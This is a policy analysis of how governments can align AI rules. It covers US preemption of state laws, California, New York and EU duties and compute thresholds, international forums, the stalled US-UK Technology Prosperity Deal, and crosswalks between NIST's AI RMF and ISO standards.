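Nobody has yet enacted the national rule. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as partly preempted. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither a president nor an agency can override state law just by announcing it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled. Federal pressure can evidently change state law even when the legal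 theory behind it is untested.

Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. Senators once rejected a broad preemption proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, it would have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day.

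The two then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections and Trahan may proceed without him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants federal law to set a minimum and opposes broad preemption, according to the commentator thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

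For now, a foreign government has to treat the two states as regulators in their own right. A European negotiator who assumes that federal law will preempt the states' rules could spend a year on an agreement that omits the only binding American rules for advanced models.

### Duplicate duties

Once the official has a list of duties, the easiest differences to handle are those where two authorities want the same work. California and New York both require a developer to publish a transparency report with the same contents before releasing a large model. California lets the developer include this information in a longer document, such as a system card, the safety report that developers already publish with a new model. The EU's Code also calls for a safety framework much like the one the two states require, so one team could write a core document for all three.

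California's and New York's paperwork requirements still differ slightly. Both states require large developers to submit a summary every three months of the risks from using their models internally. A developer can change this schedule in California by notifying the state, but New York must agree to the change. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of ownership and pay a share of the regulator's costs, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm DWT.

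Duplicate duties add no protection, so they should be removed first. Both state laws already provide a way to remove one of them. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, and New York's regulator has a similar power. In both states, the federal rule can be a guidance document. NIST could therefore write reporting guidance that satisfied both states, using the same form as the EU's Code, without waiting for Congress. The states would still have to accept the guidance. Neither law lets developers follow foreign rules instead, so a US document would have to adopt the European form.

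### Stricter duties that one product can meet

Other duties differ in degree, and a developer can satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest. California gives it 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours, counted from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. The EU's Code sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. California's expert panel has proposed 48 hours. (Governments also define an incident differently, which is a separate problem.)

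A developer that reports everything within 48 hours would meet nearly all these deadlines, though both states require notice within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Early reports contain more guesses, but both states let the developer file a correction.

Differences of this kind often cost little to leave in place, even though they look like obvious candidates for harmonisation. A company that already has staff on call to meet New York's 72-hour deadline gains little if California also moves to 72 hours. The official should ask how much the strictest rule adds to the product's cost, and whether anyone would relax it.

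### One model and two thresholds

Compute thresholds need more care, because a model can fall under one law but not another. Suppose the developer's model has 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Engineers often estimate training compute at six operations per parameter per token. That gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations, or about 5 × 10^25. Meta reported a similar figure, 3.8 × 10^25, for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

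The figure is five times the EU's threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and so classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but if the Commission disagrees, the extra duties in the table apply in full.

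In California, the same model is at half the threshold, because SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York uses the same figure, and South Korea's threshold starts at 10^26. The developer could release the model in Los Angeles without a transparency report, and state law would encourage but not require it to report a critical incident.

How the developer counts operations could change the answer. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. If the developer spent another 6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26, making the model a frontier model in both states. The AI Act's preamble also mentions generating synthetic training data, which California's definition does not list, so two careful engineers could reach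 different totals for the same model. Governments that want to compare thresholds should first agree on what to count.

The gap between the thresholds proved important in December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that this count includes reinforcement learning, as California's does. A reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded the threshold. If so, Anthropic is a "frontier developer" in California, but its duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents cover only those largest models.

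Anthropic supported SB 53 but now considers its threshold of 10^26 FLOPs too high. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that this threshold left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for recommending a rule that it expects to affect it more than most rivals, but outsiders can't check whether it would while other developers keep their figures secret.

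There are two ways to close the gap. The Commission could raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, which developers would welcome, but most of the year's Claude models would then fall outside the presumption. California could instead lower its threshold to 10^25. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, taking account of thresholds in international standards. The department must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation, to the extent that the definition suits the state law's purpose. New York would have to amend its own law to match.

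Even a shared compute threshold would become outdated, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared this measure with a capability index and found that it can also rank models wrongly. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on the index while o3 scored 149. By these figures, a limit on loss would have applied to the less capable model first.

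The AI Act partly allows for this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. The American federal test measures hacking ability directly instead of compute, which is probably the better approach for that one danger. But a developer can estimate compute before training begins, while no one can test a model until it is built. A sensible common rule might use compute to decide which models to test, then base the developer's duties on the results.

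### Duties that cannot both be met

National rules contradict each other less often than companies' complaints suggest. The clearest contradictions concern what a model may say. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that undermines state power. A July 2025 order by Trump requires language models that federal agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and without ideological bias. The Chinese rules would bar a public chatbot from freely discussing the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but a model that refused to discuss it would be very unlikely to meet the American requirement. A developer that wanted to serve both the Chinese public and US agencies would need two versions of its model. Negotiators can do little to resolve this conflict, and they have little reason to try because the leading American companies don't offer their chatbots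 in China.

Secrecy could cause a more serious conflict between allies' rules. Suppose the National Security Agency tells the developer that its model exceeds the classified hacking threshold, and the European Commission then uses its powers under the AI Act to demand all the developer's test results. The developer might break American law by handing over that finding and European law by withholding it. California's law avoids the problem by letting developers redact documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect secrets it receives, but that doesn't help a company that isn't allowed to share them. The US and the EU could settle this by agreeing on a channel between cleared officials, preferably before the first case.

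Some contradictions appear only when engineers work through the numbers. In the earlier hiring example, 50 of 100 applicants in group A were qualified and 20 of 100 in group B. Suppose one country required equal error rates for both groups, and another required the tool to select group B at least 0.8 times as often as group A. If the tool picks 80% of qualified applicants, it can meet both rules only by also picking at least 40% of the *unqualified* ones. At 40%, it would select 60 people from group A (40 qualified and 20 unqualified) and 48 from group B (16 qualified and 32 unqualified), a ratio of 0.8. The tool would meet both rules, but no employer would buy it because two-thirds of those selected from group B would be unqualified.

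Officials should be wary of claims that two rules conflict when the people making them have an interest in finding a conflict. The FTC's proposed statement relies on the theory that a state law against discriminatory outcomes can force a developer to alter truthful outputs, and so to deceive consumers in breach of federal law. But a developer that told customers how it had adjusted its tool would not obviously be deceiving anyone. Before accepting that two duties conflict, officials should check whether a developer could meet both through a disclosure, a redaction, a licence or a second version of the product.

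### The divides beneath the rules

Better drafting cannot remove some differences between national rules, because governments disagree about what AI law is for. Each government's choice of regulator suggests what it wants the law to do. California sends incident reports to its disaster agency, and New York sends them to its financial regulator, which has long experience with cybersecurity. The NSA decides which models the American federal framework covers. China's lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration, which also polices online speech. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, which oversees the single market.

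One of these disagreements is over whether harm to rights counts as a danger. In California and New York, a catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not meet that definition. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so the Commission could ask the developer about such a case. Both definitions cover bioweapons and hacking.

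Governments also disagree about whether to compel developers or persuade them, although the two approaches overlap more than they appear to. The EU's Code is voluntary, but a developer that ignores it is still subject to the AI Act. California lets large developers write their own safety frameworks and fines those that don't follow them. A company that signed the White House accord faces no such consequence for breaking it. A British official would therefore learn more about an American commitment by asking what happens when a company breaks it than by asking whether it is "voluntary".

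The EU regulates AI across the economy through one law, whereas the UK leaves it to the regulators of each sector. A European official dealing with the hiring tool would therefore have several British counterparts, including the data protection authority and the equality body. But sector supervisors in the EU also address AI risks. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. Financial supervisors in London and Frankfurt may find it easier to agree on a rule for banks than their governments would on a rule for AI.

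### The case for leaving some differences

Differences between national rules can be useful. Nobody knows the right threshold, deadline or audit method for advanced AI, and if every country used the same rule, it would take longer to find out whether it was a bad one. The compute threshold is the best evidence of this. If the EU had adopted 10^26 in 2024 to match the American figure of the time, no binding law with a compute threshold would now presume that models below that figure need closer attention. Separate rules also let one regulator catch what another missed.

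California's 2025 expert report accepted the importance of aligning standards to reduce the burden on developers but insisted on the state's "fundamental obligation" to keep its citizens safe, as quoted in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025).

Supporters of alignment can answer that governments learn from different rules only if they can compare the results. They learn very little if California and the EU count compute differently, or if the NSA keeps its threshold secret. Waiting can also make alignment harder. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, said at a May 2026 discussion reported by Broadband Breakfast that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws. The same is probably true between countries, since each new law creates a regulator and a compliance industry that would rather keep it.

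Another objection is that a model released in a lenient country can harm people in stricter ones. This is a strong argument for a common minimum but not for identical rules. Trahan's proposal would create such a minimum within the United States, but Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". American courts could decide that, but governments that share no court would have to write their minimum in terms anyone can check, such as a deadline in hours or a published test.

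## Choosing a forum and a form of agreement

After finding which rules conflict, an official has to decide whom to negotiate with and whether to ask for a binding text. Two governments can usually agree faster than twenty, but their agreement does little for a developer that also sells in the other eighteen countries. Two governments can also sign a binding treaty, whereas the UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI are nonbinding even though nearly every country is a member.

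| Forum | Who takes part | Legal force | Speed | Durability | American position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral memorandum | Two governments | Usually none | Months | Either side can stop | Signed with the UK, Japan and South Korea in 2025 |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | None | Months | Agenda changes with each year's chair | Joined a statement on AI and prosperity in June 2025 |
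| OECD | 38 members, plus others that adopt its principles | None for its AI principles | A year or more | Permanent staff | Still a member, but critical of its AI work |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | None | About a year | No permanent staff; each host sets the theme | Refused to sign in Paris in 2025, signed in New Delhi in 2026 |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None | A year | Agenda changes with each year's chair | Opposed new AI institutions in September 2026 |
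| UN dialogue and scientific panel | All 193 members | None | Years | Permanent institution | Voted against the panel's membership in February 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention | European states and others that join | Binding on those that ratify | Years | Members must formally withdraw | Signed in 2024, not ratified |

The G7 can move quickly because its members are few and already close. In 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, they agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in about five months, and companies can now report through the OECD on how they follow it. But the G7 does not include South Korea, which has a binding AI law, or China or India.

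The OECD works more slowly, but it has a permanent staff that can maintain a definition or collect data after ministerial meetings end. That probably helped its definition of an AI system spread into so many laws. The United States backed the OECD's AI principles during Trump's first term and remains a member, despite the criticism of the OECD in the AI Action Plan.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced models. Six months later in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and several governments agreed to link their testing institutes, an agreement that led to the Network. Later hosts changed the summits' focus. France called its 2025 meeting an "Action" summit, and India called its 2026 meeting an "Impact" summit.

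At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation, and the United States declined to sign the joint statement (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Britain didn't sign either. A year later in New Delhi, the United States joined China and dozens of other countries in signing a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives, in the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. American officials evidently decide whether to sign a summit declaration based on its text, and will sign if it requires little of them.

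In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses evidence about AI without prescribing policy, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others. The Dialogue's first sessions are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

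The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the only binding treaty in the table. Its convention requires countries that join to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, or when companies use it on their behalf. Each country can decide how to deal with the risks from other companies, and national security is exempt. The Biden administration signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, in September 2024, but the United States has not ratified it. Ratification might hardly change the developer's duties, because the convention leaves so much to each government.

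### The American objection and the case for universal forums

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said at an Atlantic Council event in June 2026 that the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*. Nextgov attributes this skepticism partly to concern that Russia and China could shape any standards such bodies wrote. Helberg was more open to working with other countries to identify "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination", and mentioned cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not yet decided how far to take that coordination.

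Taken literally, Helberg's objection applies to few existing forums. The OECD, the G7 and the G20 can't impose an AI rule on the United States, and the Council of Europe's convention binds only countries that ratify it. But the administration has gone further than his wording. Before Lutnick and Kratsios hosted a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September, a White House official said that Washington would ask members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Stan notes that although the G20 can't compel anyone, national governments cite its language when they act at home. If that is right, American officials have a reason to contest even a text without legal force.

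Supporters of universal forums argue that other forums leave out many countries. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. People in those countries use the same models and face the same dangers, but their governments have no say in the rules. Supporters add that an agreement without China, which has proposed a world AI body, would omit one of the two countries that build the most capable models. They also argue that most governments can't test advanced models themselves and need a risk assessment that doesn't come from a developer or a rival state.

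The argument about assessment is the hardest for the United States to answer. A scientific panel can be useful without governing anyone, so Helberg's objection to supranational governance doesn't explain the US vote against the panel. The case for negotiating rules among all countries is weaker, because a text that the United States, China and 191 other governments can accept may not require much of any of them.

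Britain is seeking a middle way by working through the G20, whose presidency it takes over from the United States in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four principles: humans should keep control of AI, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit. The British AI Security Institute is expected to publish proposed international technical standards before leaders meet in Miami this month.

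Burnham's government describes its approach as a "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The phrase suggests that Britain would go ahead without some G20 members. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), the Greek news site enikos.gr's summary of a Politico article, describes a two-stage plan. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards that companies could largely police themselves. It would later seek a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

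The timetable is the plan's most obvious weakness. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, but he hopes to conclude the compact that month. Officials don't expect a separate session on AI in Miami. Andrew Strait, who worked at the British institute until August, said fully developed standards would take years. The institute's draft could still be useful sooner, because a laboratory in Tokyo or Washington can adopt a good test method without waiting for the G20 to endorse it.

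### What the Technology Prosperity Deals contain

The Trump administration has preferred to negotiate with one country at a time. Its Technology Prosperity Deals cover AI and subjects such as quantum computing, 6G networks and fusion energy. Kratsios presented the British deal as a way of exporting American technology and "advancing pro-innovation policies worldwide", according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). The British and Japanese texts have almost the same legal terms, with one important exception.

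| | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer, 18 September 2025 | Kratsios and science minister Onoda Kimi, 28 October 2025 |
| Takes effect | "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade deal | On signature |
| Legal force | None | None |
| Money | No commitment to spend | No commitment to spend |
| Ending it | Written notice, then 180 days unless both agree on another date | Same |
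| Oversight | A ministerial group within six months of taking effect, and yearly reviews | None specified |

On AI standards, both texts rely on the countries' testing institutes. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom gives CAISI and the AI Security Institute the task of working towards "best practices in metrology and standards development for AI models". The institutes are also to exchange staff and improve their understanding of the most advanced models. For AI, metrology, the science of measurement, includes working out how to run a test so that two laboratories get the same result from the same model. Progress here would help stop two laboratories from reaching opposite verdicts on one hiring tool, but it wouldn't change what either country's law requires.

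The British deal is more precise about nuclear energy than about AI. The two governments aim to review reactor designs within two years and license sites within one, and they intend to develop "harmonized" regulation for fusion. The AI part has no deadline and doesn't mention harmonised rules. It contains only a general intention to promote "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks".

The Japanese text goes a little further. Under the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the two governments will promote mutual understanding of their AI guidelines and frameworks, "with the goal of harmonizing practices as applicable to encourage interoperability". This wording suits two countries that rely heavily on voluntary guidance. If officials acted on it, the developer might be able to use one risk file in both countries. But "as applicable" lets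 either side decide that a practice doesn't qualify, and the commitment covers only practices, not laws.

The same memorandum lists "related standards" among the Japanese and American products that the two governments will promote abroad. American officials may therefore see harmonisation partly as getting other countries to use a standard that suits American suppliers.

Both texts leave the American share of the testing work to CAISI, although the Commerce Department signed neither. Neither text gives CAISI money for the extra work. The law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) that the British text doesn't commit either government to change its laws, policies or trade rules.

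### How the British deal stalled

The British deal took three months to negotiate, according to Peter Kyle, then the business secretary, and stalled about three months after it was signed. It stalled because a clause linked it to the Economic Prosperity Deal, a broader trade agreement whose general terms the two governments had announced in May 2025. In December 2025 Kratsios said Britain would have to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before work on technology could resume, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*.

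ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* reported that Kratsios relied on Section III, which makes the memorandum operative alongside progress on trade. The drafters had written this as a condition for starting the deal, but the White House used it to stop the deal immediately, so Washington did not have to give 180 days' notice. The ministerial group, which was to meet within six months of the deal taking effect, had no firm meeting date.

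The reported American complaints concerned British rules on food and industrial goods, the tax on digital services and the Online Safety Act, which requires online platforms to protect users from harmful content. These issues had little to do with how to test AI, and officials at the AI Security Institute had no power to resolve them. Britain had made some trade concessions, including a duty-free quota for 13,000 tonnes of American beef a year, but it had not agreed to accept American food standards, according to Liberal.gr's Greek summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

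Britain also had more to lose. BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, an analysis of the suspension, argues that Britain needed the deal to show it was still attractive after Brexit, while Washington saw Britain as one partner among many. The suspension also showed France, Italy and Spain that their own digital taxes could have consequences. On that reading, tying technology to trade worked as a negotiating tactic, even though it interrupted the cooperation the deal was supposed to produce.

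The two governments resumed only part of the work, reopening the part on civil nuclear energy in January 2026. In February the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *СМИ* (2026), citing the Financial Times, that the parts on AI and quantum computing were not progressing. This fits the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026), in which Britain's trade minister, Chris Bryant, confirmed to MPs in May that the United States had paused the deal and that the ministerial group would meet only "when cooperation on the deal is resumed in full".

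Other British statements from the same period were more positive. Later in May, Bryant's own department, the Department for Business and Trade, submitted evidence to Parliament that credited the deal with £150 billion of investment commitments and did not mention the pause. *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026) reports that on 5 June Kyle told a conference in Brussels that the deal had led to £300 billion of commercial activity, and proposed a similar one with the EU. The same day, the technology department answered a question about progress on the ministerial group by referring to continuing talks, and mentioned no progress on the group (UK Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). Investment announcements are a poor guide to whether governments are aligning their standards, because companies can build data centres even if officials never meet.

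*U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reports that in August, after Trump threatened tariffs of 100%, Burnham's new government signalled that it was willing to reconsider the digital tax. But on 27 October, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still described the deal's revival as partial, with no agreement on the tax or online safety. More than a year after the signing, the nuclear part was active again, but neither government had announced that the AI part had fully resumed.

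### What continued during the suspension

The two countries' testing institutes had signed their own memorandum in 2024, with plans for staff exchanges and at least one joint test of a publicly available model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. The 2025 deal expressly left existing agreements unaffected, so suspending it did not cancel the earlier one. In March 2026, three months into the suspension, NIST still listed a memorandum with the British institute among CAISI's agreements.

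Cooperation also continued in larger groups. American officials joined a meeting of 13 countries in London on quantum technology from 30 March to 1 April. According to the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Leading quantum nations to boost cooperation following UK summit*, the group agreed to work on priorities for international quantum standards. At the time, the quantum part of the bilateral deal was reportedly at a standstill. (Both countries also belong to the Network, but it met in San Diego shortly before Kratsios announced the suspension, so that meeting is not evidence either way.)

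In September 2026 the two defence ministries announced a separate AI partnership. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes it as a joint effort to build systems that both armed forces can use. The White House evidently did not treat the trade dispute as a reason to stop all work with Britain on AI.

That same month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. The institute confirmed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the policy had changed and that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's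 Gemini 4 Argon.

When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His caution seems justified, because the institutes' 2024 memorandum survived the suspension but didn't guarantee the British testers access to a model. These events also don't show how much testing the two institutes did together in 2026, as opposed to staying in touch.

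Britain has meanwhile made agreements with other countries. Its institute signed a memorandum with Australia's in May 2026 on shared research and best practice in testing, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. In October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that now includes interoperable AI security standards "to enable recognition" of good practices. The text, reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, is more specific about the purpose of common standards than either American memorandum above. Britain and the EU also plan to launch a digital partnership in early 2027 that could cover AI safety, according to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*.

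These agreements give Britain some protection if the United States withdraws cooperation again. They can't replace American cooperation, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, not in Canada or Australia. If the United States stays out, three or four allies may settle on a test method that American officials had no part in writing.

### Binding and non-binding agreements

A binding treaty with Britain would still have given Washington a way out if it had contained the same trade condition. The condition did at least as much damage as the agreement's lack of legal force. Japan's memorandum has no such condition, but this may only be because Washington had already reached a tariff deal with Tokyo and needed less leverage.

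Binding agreements don't always last longer on paper. A country can leave the Council of Europe's convention about three months after giving notice, while the non-binding British and Japanese memoranda set a default of 180 days. The advantage of binding agreements is that they create a legal duty while they are in force. A government that breaks one has to defend itself under international law, and a government that wants to leave must do so openly. It can abandon a non-binding memorandum simply by not scheduling the next meeting.

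Binding agreements are also slow, which matters more for AI than for most subjects. Negotiators spent about two years on the convention before it opened for signature, and each country then had to ratify it. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If officials had written a test for hacking ability into a treaty in 2024, it would have been badly out of date by 2026. Officials can revise a memorandum or its technical annex as soon as both sides agree.

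The form should therefore depend on what the agreement has to change. Suppose the American and British testing institutes want to use the same method for measuring how well the developer's model can break into computer networks. Neither needs a new law for that. A memorandum between them would be enough, provided that it names the people responsible, doesn't depend on a trade deal and lets them publish the method. Either side could then keep using the method if the other dropped out. The method could later go to the OECD, the G20 or a standards body for wider use.

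If Parliament required developers to test their models, a non-binding memorandum couldn't guarantee that British regulators would accept an American test instead. A developer would need to know that the American result still counted on the day it released its model. Britain would have to allow its regulators to accept foreign results under its own law, and a binding agreement could then oblige both governments to keep accepting them.

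## Mapping terms and frameworks onto one another

Governments that have agreed to cooperate can begin by comparing their existing documents, which requires no new law and commits neither side to anything. The resulting comparison is called a crosswalk, and one of the documents compared is usually NIST's AI RMF.

NIST's AI RMF has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture. Map covers what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it might harm. Measure covers testing for those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and the categories into 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome in a sentence or two. Under Measure 2.11, for instance, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results.

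### How to make a crosswalk

1. Fix the versions. In January 2023 NIST mapped the AI RMF to the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management. Only in August 2025 did INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), from an American standards committee for information technology, replace it with a table for the published text.
2. Split each text into provisions. INCITS matched ISO/IEC 23894 with the AI RMF's four functions, but INCITS's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF (1.0)* (2025), on impact assessments, goes down to the categories. Large units save work and hide gaps. A developer that sees all of Govern matched with a dozen clauses can't tell whether any of them concerns staff training.
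3. Match the provisions, starting from one text and then again from the other. One provision often needs several counterparts.
4. Grade each match as full, partial or none. NIST has published a finer scale, on which a provision can equal another, contain it, fall inside it, overlap with it or have no relationship to it. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) applies this scale to ISO/IEC 42001, and records "no relationship" for the clause on the standard's scope. Entries like that are useful because they show a developer where it has new work to do.
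5. Have both sides review the result. People tend to read their own system's meaning into a foreign text, and an official from the other country is more likely to notice.

Many published crosswalks leave out the last two steps. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists tables that outsiders submit. NIST's staff check that each one reflects the AI RMF accurately, but they do not promise to check the other document. NIST also warns that a listing is not an endorsement and does not imply that either text fully covers the other.

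### Counting matches with ISO/IEC 42001

Microsoft provided the crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 on NIST's website, which is detailed enough that its entries can be counted. ISO/IEC 42001 has 32 lowest-level clauses, which describe how to run a management system, and an annex of 38 controls, which are more specific measures such as recording where training data came from.

| Counting from | Provisions | With at least one match | Share |
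|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF subcategories | 72 | 72 | 100% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 clauses | 32 | 27 | 84% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 annex controls | 38 | 38 | 100% |
| All of ISO/IEC 42001 | 70 | 65 | 93% |

The five unmatched clauses cover the needs of interested parties, planning changes to the management system, operational planning, and creating and updating documents, which takes up two clauses. ISO puts nearly identical clauses into its standards on quality and information security. Companies can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, and these clauses give auditors something to inspect. Nobody certifies companies to the AI RMF, so NIST had less reason to include them.

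The other reason for the difference is that Microsoft's table has a row for every subcategory but none for an ISO clause without a matching subcategory. Someone starting from the ISO clauses could probably have matched the one on interested parties to Govern 5.1, which is about feedback from outsiders. The 93% therefore slightly understates the overlap.

The 100% figure is more misleading because Microsoft did not grade the matches, so a loose match counts as much as an exact one. A reviewer might grade three of them as follows.

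| AI RMF subcategory | Microsoft's match in ISO/IEC 42001 | Possible grade |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.1: document who is responsible for managing AI risks | Roles, responsibilities and authorities, plus six others | Full |
| Measure 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias | Assess impacts on individuals, groups and society | Partial, since a company can describe an impact without measuring it |
| Measure 2.2: protect the human subjects of evaluations and make them representative | Verify and validate the system | Close to none |

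Because the match is only partial, the developer of the hiring tool could have a good ISO impact assessment and still lack figures on how often the tool rejects qualified applicants from each group.

The table also has plain mistakes. Microsoft used the draft's number B.2.2 for "AI policy" in several rows and for "Customers" in another, and Govern 5.2 appears twice with different matches. A second reviewer should have caught these. Small companies will find it harder to catch them, because they would have to buy the ISO standard to check.

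### Singapore and Japan

NIST's crosswalks with Asian governments come closer to the two-sided method. In October 2023 it published one between the AI RMF and AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA. In May 2025 IMDA provided another between AI Verify and the Generative AI Profile, NIST's supplement on systems that produce text and images. Japan's AI safety institute issued a crosswalk of terms for the country's AI guidelines for business in April 2024 and one of concepts that September. Starting with terms is sensible, because two officials who mean different things by "risk" will match the wrong provisions. A South Korean body added its own crosswalk in December 2024.

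NIST names itself as the provider of only three of the crosswalks on its list, all from 2023. The rest came from foreign bodies, Microsoft, INCITS, a software trade association and a university centre. These outside contributions have let the work continue through a change of president, but a company that wants to use the same paperwork for two frameworks has some reason to overstate how closely they match.

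### The Trade and Technology Council

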